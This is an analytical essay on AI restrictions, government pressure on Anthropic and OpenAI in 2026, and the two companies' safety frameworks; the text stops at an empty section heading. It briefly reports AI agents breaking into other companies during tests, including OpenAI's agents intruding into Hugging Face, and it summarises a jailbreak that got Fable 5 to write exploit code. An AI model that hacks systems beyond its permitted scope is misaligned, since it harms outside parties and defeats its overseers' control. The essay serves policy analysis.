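Paternalism means limiting people's choices for their own good. The argument against it is that competent adults may take risks with their own lives, and that a software company has no special authority to stop them. This argument applies to many limits on sexual content, companionship and personal health advice, but not to limits on biological weapons or hacking, because those protect other people.

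A company can reply that it doesn't have to sell every legal product, and that a customer who wants erotica can go elsewhere. This reply is convincing when customers have a real choice, but less so if a handful of companies all impose the same limits. A company may also be unable to tell which users are adults, or which are in crisis.

Zuckerberg also objects to the values companies train into their models. He thinks an AI system should share its user's goals, and that most companies instead train their models to enforce a "centralized dogma." But he accepts "important legal and safety boundaries," so he and his rivals disagree mainly about which restrictions count as safety measures rather than dogma.

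The complaint about political bias is different, because a restriction can be biased without being paternalistic. There is some evidence for it. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers. A perceived bias may not be real, but the result is harder to dismiss as a partisan grievance because Democrats perceived it too.

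Critics disagree about the cause of the bias. WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, an adviser to President Trump, who called it "100% intentional" and pointed to a Google tool that had depicted George Washington as Black. Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse, and the attempt went wrong. A model can also pick up a subtler slant from its training text without anyone intending it.

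### The order on "woke" AI

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

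The order covers only what the government buys, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can meet the demand for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing the model's written instructions, specifications or test results. If a vendor violates its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, it has to pay for the model's removal.

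That December, White House budget director Russell Vought issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to request at least a vendor's acceptable use rules, technical documentation, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask which kinds of output the vendor's safety filters restrict. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

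None of this prohibits a company from blocking help with weapons or hacking. Most vendors mainly have to document the instructions their models have been given, and critics of silent limits want similar documentation.

Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that the order therefore defines bias partly by the government's position on contested issues. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to fight the order, which he called "patently unconstitutional." His letter also cited a statement by Grok that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, though chatbots' claims about their own training are unreliable.

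In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the revised clause would require contractors to ensure that models are developed and monitored according to the two principles. The privacy group EPIC and its partners objected that the government could test models against its own undefined standard and cancel contracts with developers that failed. Each administration could then use an order meant to keep politics out of AI models to impose its own views.

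### How companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias that autumn, and both counted refusals against a model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles. The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but that share is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

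Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair taking opposite sides of a political topic, and checked whether both sides got equally good help. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports these shares of even-handed answers:

| Model | Developer | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
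| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

Llama 4 also refused most often, 9% of the time. The Claude models refused 3% to 5% of the time, and Grok almost never did. So nine months before Zuckerberg accused other companies of enforcing a dogma, his company's model did worst on a test of political fairness. Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model to grade it, which calls for some caution, but GPT-5's ratings of even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that another measure might give quite different results.

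It is unclear how much the order changed. It may have affected publicity more than training. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's publication as a response to the administration's campaign against "woke AI," but Anthropic had trained its models to be even-handed since early 2024 and had published assessments of their political bias since February 2025, five months before the order.

Anthropic argues, as its critics do, that a model which refuses to engage with some political arguments fails to respect the user's independence. This argument holds for limits on opinions and on what adults do in private, but not for limits that protect other people, and a company can be strict about biology without being strict about politics.

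### Is it worse to release a dangerous model?

Critics on the other side object that the developer earns money from releasing a model while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. If a model helps someone spread a disease or shut down a hospital's computers, most of the victims will not be its users. These critics argue that if the developer also knows its safeguards are unreliable, it has a duty to delay the release, just as a drug company may not sell an untested drug merely because some patients want it.

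Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta soon after models from several companies, including Meta's own, hacked other companies during tests. He asked what makes Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something far smarter and faster. In his view, no company has yet earned the right to build such systems, and limiting what customers may ask does not change that.

Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power and leaves out whether anyone can control the machines. He compares Zuckerberg's plan to making the world safe from dragons by giving everybody a dragon. After the recent break-ins, he doesn't see why companies should improve such models faster and give them to more people at once.

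The charge also covers models that companies haven't released. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for its costly efforts to fix the problem, but called the incident "a complete failure of safety culture." If he is right, a company can wrong outsiders by carelessly running a dangerous model on its own computers. Classifiers and vetting, which control what customers do, would not prevent that.

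Some of the people building these models share the worry. On July 28, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to help create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, also signed. The signers understand the technology and could lose money if development slowed, so their concern is hard to dismiss as marketing. But they asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much less than the pause Aguirre wants, and they could sign and keep working on the models.

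The most common defense of releasing a model is that somebody else will release a similar one anyway, and Kimi K3 made this more plausible. But the defense fails for the first company to release a new ability, because nobody else has released it yet. It is also partly circular, since each company that relies on it gives the others the same excuse.

A better defense is that a developer can release most of a model and block the dangerous parts, so that patients and programmers don't have to wait until every problem is solved. If the safeguards work, this is an answer to critics who want to hold back whole models because users might misuse them. It is a weaker answer to Aguirre, who fears that the systems themselves will escape control.

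Zuckerberg and Aguirre share one objection to companies such as Anthropic. Zuckerberg writes that he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future." He concludes that the fears are exaggerated, while Aguirre concludes that companies should stop building it. Anthropic answers that less careful developers would otherwise lead. That justifies its work only if its presence makes the outcome safer, which outsiders can't easily check.

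The case for stricter limits is strongest for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because the developer can't recall it after release. Zuckerberg made a similar point in 2025, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). The case is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's computers and whose likely harms are small enough to correct once noticed.

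### Which objections can be met?

Many people who criticize a restriction could accept it under different conditions. Some object because the company hides the restriction, some because a private company makes the decision, and others because only certain people get access. The table shows which remedy would address each objection.

| Objection | Gated access | Disclosure | Public oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
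| Any restriction is wrong | No | No | No |
| The company hides the restriction | No | Yes | Only if the overseers make it public |
| A private company decides | No, because the company chooses the users | No, though outsiders can criticize the decision | Yes, if the overseers answer to the public |
| Some people get access and others don't | Partly, for those who qualify | No, though it shows who is left out | Partly, through fair rules and appeals |

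Hardly anyone in the July debate fully endorses the first objection. Zuckerberg accepts safety boundaries, and the open letter's signatories accept protections against "real and demonstrated harms."

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to private companies making these decisions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he agrees that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons. But he objects to Fable 5's silent limit because Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make," and making the limit visible did not resolve that objection. He proposes a research commons, with public and charitable funding, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private company. This would give more people a say, though somebody would still have to decide who could join and which experiments were too dangerous.

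Gated access can make inequality worse, because a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no staff may struggle to prove its good intentions. The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* raises the problem of unequal access from a Southeast Asian perspective. Open-weight models don't entirely solve this problem, because people still need computers powerful enough to run them.

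Public oversight is the only one of the three remedies that takes the decision away from the company. Sam Altman has said he wants government to make decisions about slowing AI down, so that they go through a democratic process. Meta's board, which now approves the company's safety criteria, is a weaker check, since Zuckerberg describes Meta as "founder-controlled." But a government can abuse this power too, as critics of the federal neutrality rules fear. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly calls the choice between a controlling elite and Meta's plan false, and lists independent audits, legal liability and rules for high-risk uses among the alternatives. With these, a company could still decide what to release, but it would have to justify the decision to outsiders and pay for some of the harm if it was wrong.

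## What happens when governments demand looser or tighter limits?

In 2026, the US government asked Anthropic to loosen some limits and tighten others. In February, it demanded that the company drop two limits on military use. In June, it decided that the safeguards on Fable 5 were too easy to bypass and issued an order that led Anthropic to take the model off the market.

### The Pentagon's demand

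In July 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the department use Claude more freely than ordinary customers could, including for offensive hacking. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

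That fall, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, a concern that a promise to obey the law would not have met.

The department objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious problem for a commander with minutes to decide. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts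 that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over how the military lawfully uses a vital system.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

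Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work.

### What did OpenAI accept?

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow "any lawful use," so OpenAI probably accepted the condition Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left room for surveillance of US citizens, according to Axios.

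OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer," a different kind of protection from Anthropic's. Anthropic's contract named two forbidden uses, but the company could not detect a violation. A technical safeguard can block a request, but only if it detects the forbidden use, and a request to sort phone records can look the same in a lawful investigation as in mass surveillance.

Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department had said "straight up lies" in a February 27 memo to his staff that leaked the following week. In his view, Anthropic was out of favor because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept its limits. The memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because Amodei was writing angrily about a competitor that had just taken his company's place.

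The memo is better evidence of how hard it would be for the two companies to hold a limit together. In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman (2026) asks how much cooperation on safety anyone can expect from leaders who distrust each other this much. If OpenAI had refused the same two uses, the department would have had fewer good alternatives. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests he did not expect the companies to act together.

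### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism without giving it a chance to respond first. She also found that the department had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

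The government had also acted as if it didn't fear sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a possible contract. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos in April, according to news reports cited by the court. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

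Anthropic lost in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. On September 25, it ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

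The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, even though Lin rejected the much broader ban. Contractors may go further than the appeals court's ruling requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise them to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude only for its payroll might decide that keeping it isn't worth the legal risk.

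Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology industry association, shares some of this concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of the rules. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

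### Could Anthropic afford to refuse?

The agreement was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Spread over two years, $200 million is at most $100 million a year. That is about half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Goldman reports had just passed $19 billion in early March.

Hegseth's ban on dealing with contractors threatened far more because, taken literally, it would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell computing to both Anthropic and the military. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that by April 8 a California judge had blocked plans for the broader government ban. Anthropic could hold its position partly because the court had removed the worst penalties.

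Claude's rise to the top of Apple's download chart shows that many people noticed the refusal and probably approved of it. But it is weak evidence that refusing helped Anthropic commercially, because downloads are free and a short burst of them can put an app at the top. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by 36% in the two weeks before Goldman's article, but only the last few days of that period came after the refusal, and Goldman attributes the growth to strong demand for Claude's programming skills.

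The limits were also narrower than the publicity suggested. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that the military had used Claude, through a system built by the software company Palantir, to help identify and prioritize targets in Iran. Neither limit prohibited this as long as people made the decisions. Anthropic had also loosened its general safety policy that same week, so it was not resisting every kind of pressure.

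Anthropic could refuse to take part in autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, but it could not stop the department from using another company's model. Its refusal may still have affected others, because it drew attention to OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI had to explain publicly how it would prevent the same abuses. But other companies also saw the government penalize Anthropic for keeping its restrictions. Such a penalty can make dropping a restriction worthwhile even if doing so brings in no new customers, whereas in the simple race model, a penalty for dropping one can keep both labs careful.

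### The June order

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

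Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could also write the exploit. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, frontier developers would have to stop releasing new models.

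The comparison with other models is a strong argument against the order, because an attacker could have used one of them. But officials had some reason to worry about the bypass itself, since Amazon's researchers had got past one of the safeguards that was supposed to make Fable 5 safe to sell. Officials could not immediately know whether someone else would get further. Anthropic answered that it had built in a wide safety margin, so a person who got just past the safeguards would still be far from the most dangerous abilities. Its testers had found no universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole range of dangerous abilities.

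Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that about 20 customers could use the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's own risk threshold. The company also said this kind of access process shouldn't become "the long-term default."

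| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | |
| June 12 | Suspends both models after the government's order | |
| June 26 | Gets approval to restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations | Limits GPT-5.6 to approved customers |
| July 1 | Restores Fable 5 worldwide, a day after the government lifts its controls | |
| July 9 | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

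For five days, approved organizations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. A reasonable explanation is that the government knew who was using Mythos 5.

### Did Anthropic's own warnings invite the order?

Some of Trump's allies blamed Amodei. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April, "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon," and got everyone worried. Sacks also conceded that there was "some truth" to the warning.

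Anthropic had also asked for government involvement, and it repeated in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In the newsletter article *Fable is Back*, Alberto concludes that Anthropic "engineered its own subordination" because it prefers controlled development to an open race.

Sacks is probably right that the warnings made officials more alert. But the immediate cause was Amazon's report, and the government also restricted OpenAI, whose chief executive had mocked Anthropic's warnings as marketing. If Anthropic had said less, officials might still have reacted the same way to the models' hacking ability, but later and with less time to prepare. Anthropic had also asked for a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules based on technical facts. The government instead acted on a Friday evening and did not specify its concern in writing.

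### Did it help Chinese rivals?

The security expert Alex Stamos told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do." He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he knows the field but also has a business interest in access to good models.

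The direct damage was probably small. Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales but could continue its research, and its revenue grew by nearly half in the following quarter. The order may have done more harm to customers' trust in American suppliers. A foreign company that builds its product on Fable 5 now knows that the US government can cut off its access within hours. It can't cut off access to an open-weight model the company has already downloaded. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that the episode gives other countries a strong reason to develop their own models or find less restrictive partners. Such a shift would take years to show up in sales.

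### The classifier that returned with Fable 5

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a recall.

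Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would disrupt ordinary programming. The technique was to ask the model to find and fix flaws in code, which programmers routinely do when they debug. A classifier can't reliably tell whether a flaw is a security problem before somebody has looked for it.

The best measurement of the cost comes from Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional tasks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's success rates in June and July:

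| Type of task | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: debugging from records of a running system | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Software: both types together | about 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all the loss was in debugging, as expected from the classifier's design. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the software tasks, so Fable 5's lead over it shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. The lead would shrink by this much if Opus 4.8 had done about half of a typical mix of these tasks. Mercor does not report how many tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. The true share may be lower if the classifier mostly interrupted tasks on which Fable 5 was much better, or if switching models mid-task ruined some of the work.

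Fable 5's score on BridgeBench, another coding test, reportedly fell much further, from 86.2 to 25.9. Fallback to a weaker model is unlikely to explain this on its own. Even if Opus 4.8 had answered every question, the score would have fallen only to Opus 4.8's own level. For fallback to explain the whole drop, Opus 4.8 would have to score 25.9 or less, and the gap between it and Fable 5 would be three times as large as the one Mercor found.

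Blocked tasks may have counted as failures, which would help explain the drop. In that case, if Fable 5 did as well as before on the tasks it was allowed to finish, the classifier would have had to block about 70% of all tasks. The score would then mostly measure how often the classifier blocked tasks rather than how well the model could program. Changes to the test could also have contributed to the drop. The problem of blocked tasks had also come up in June, when *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on a test called ProgramBench.

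On some kinds of work, a programmer whose software had no fallback could have lost as much as the BridgeBench figure suggests. Most users got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, so Mercor's result is a better guide to what they lost. Fable 5 still came first on Mercor's software test after the change, even though the safeguard reduced its performance.

### How much choice did the companies have?

Anthropic thought its original safeguards were good enough but had to tighten them to sell the model. In February, the government had mainly been a customer whose business Anthropic could give up. In June, the government acted as a regulator and could block sales to anyone abroad, which in practice meant blocking all sales.

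OpenAI formally had slightly more choice. An executive order Trump signed on June 2 set up government reviews of up to 30 days before a model's release and described participation as voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product overnight, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman called government testing good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick." Altman did not say what OpenAI had changed.

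The government's restrictions reduced one kind of competitive pressure. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI could not win over Fable 5's users with a general release of GPT-5.6, because the government was holding that back too. A company acting alone can't delay its competitors' releases. But the protection was accidental and incomplete, since the government negotiated with each company separately and Chinese developers faced no such limit.

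Anthropic did not regain full authority over its releases when the controls ended. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly says that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. According to Alberto, Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say which circumstances would count. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, with no law behind it. Without such a law, a company can't know in advance which safeguards will be enough.

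## Do companies' safety policies allow weaker safeguards when rivals have them?

When no law spells out which safeguards are enough, a company mostly follows its own published safety framework. Where state law requires large developers to publish a framework, they still write it themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

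OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both include a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI sets a fixed requirement and lists the conditions for relaxing it. Anthropic has no fixed duty to delay, but it lists the situations in which it promises to do so.

### How a safety framework works

A typical framework has an ability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, and a rule on what happens if the safeguard is missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI runs automated tests and sometimes adds expert reviews or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

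A model that crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before release. If the company's Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards too weak, it can recommend better ones or a narrower release, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it is supposed to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

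OpenAI compares the help a model gives in biology with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If companies instead compared each new model with whatever was already on sale, one dangerous release would make every later model look safer, because each would add less to what attackers could already do. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous model stays above the threshold however many rivals match it. Competitor clauses can still let a company relax its response to the danger.

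### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but it has to meet these conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
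3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The day after OpenAI published the framework, Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and others had criticized the line about adjusting requirements. OpenAI's announcement listed the conditions for doing so right after that line, and they don't allow the company to loosen its requirements only because a rival has weaker safeguards.

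But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions, and it doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk. The fourth condition is also easiest to meet when a rival has no safeguards at all, because almost any filter is then more protective. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

Rivals' safeguards can also influence OpenAI's even if it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. It could therefore accept a weaker safeguard without OpenAI having to meet the four conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still learn of such a decision.

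### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI may already have had a chance to use its clause. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Open-weight models were following closely behind closed ones at hacking, so by September somebody may have released an equally capable model that anyone could run without safeguards. If so, OpenAI could have cited that model to justify relaxing its protections, but it says it strengthened them with each launch.

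It also accepted substantial delays and additional computing when it found that Astra might be Critical. Besides the two-week pause in some training, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same computers. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause when explaining its decision to release Astra.

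However, OpenAI's written policy lagged behind its practice. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might have reached that level, it was still planning an update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

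The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused much of the work but continued some smaller training under tighter controls. This complied with the framework only if the safeguards OpenAI described in August met that standard, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

### What Anthropic changed in February

Anthropic's earlier rule, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a simpler public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original promise to pause development if safeguards for the next level of ability weren't ready.

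On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

The lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, close monitoring of its own AI development, and public reports on the risks.

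In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company adds three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
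| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' protection, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. It does say it would strongly consider a pause even in cases its promises don't cover. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

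The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. The term means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is helping to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to this level, so neither promise applied to the release of Fable 5.

Some protections don't depend on what competitors do. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its original ones for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It can make its biology classifier more precise, as it did in August, but under its current policy it can't drop the protection just because a rival has none.

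Anthropic's main reason for the change was the danger of pausing alone while less careful companies took the lead, but it also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen." Giving up the old promise in advance is easier to defend than giving it up once rivals were pulling ahead, when the company would have had an obvious commercial motive. But it also means Anthropic stopped promising restraint before it knew whether rivals would put it in that position.

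GovAI considers the value of being honest about these constraints and the danger that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The case for honesty is good, because a promise that a company would break under pressure has little value. But a believable promise can slow rivals down, as in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. Anthropic gave up some of that influence over rivals when it said it could not make such a commitment alone.

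### Comparing the two clauses

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead in highly capable models |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; the board and a separate trust must also approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
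| What may be weakened | Safeguards in the same area, but not to the rival's level | The promise to delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Disclosure | Required, with evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | Required in a Risk Report if industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on comparison with rivals; it may redact parts |
| Has the company used it? | No announced use | Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it was preparing for had not arisen |

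The two companies' policies treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI must confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards before lowering its own, so it must keep them if it is unsure. Anthropic's first promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, so it probably has no duty to delay if it is only 70% sure of its lead. Since companies often know little about one another's unreleased models, this difference could matter more than the exact wording of the triggers.

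Anthropic's disclosure rules are more detailed, however. If it relies on the argument that its own models add little to an already high risk, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. How much these disclosures help depends on the quality of its Risk Reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's questions about the reports' methods.

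Anthropic's promise to delay also makes competitive pressure unusually easy to recognize. Outsiders normally have to guess whether a company loosened a restriction because its lead had shrunk. If Anthropic ends such a delay because it no longer has a significant lead, that reason will already be written in its policy.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

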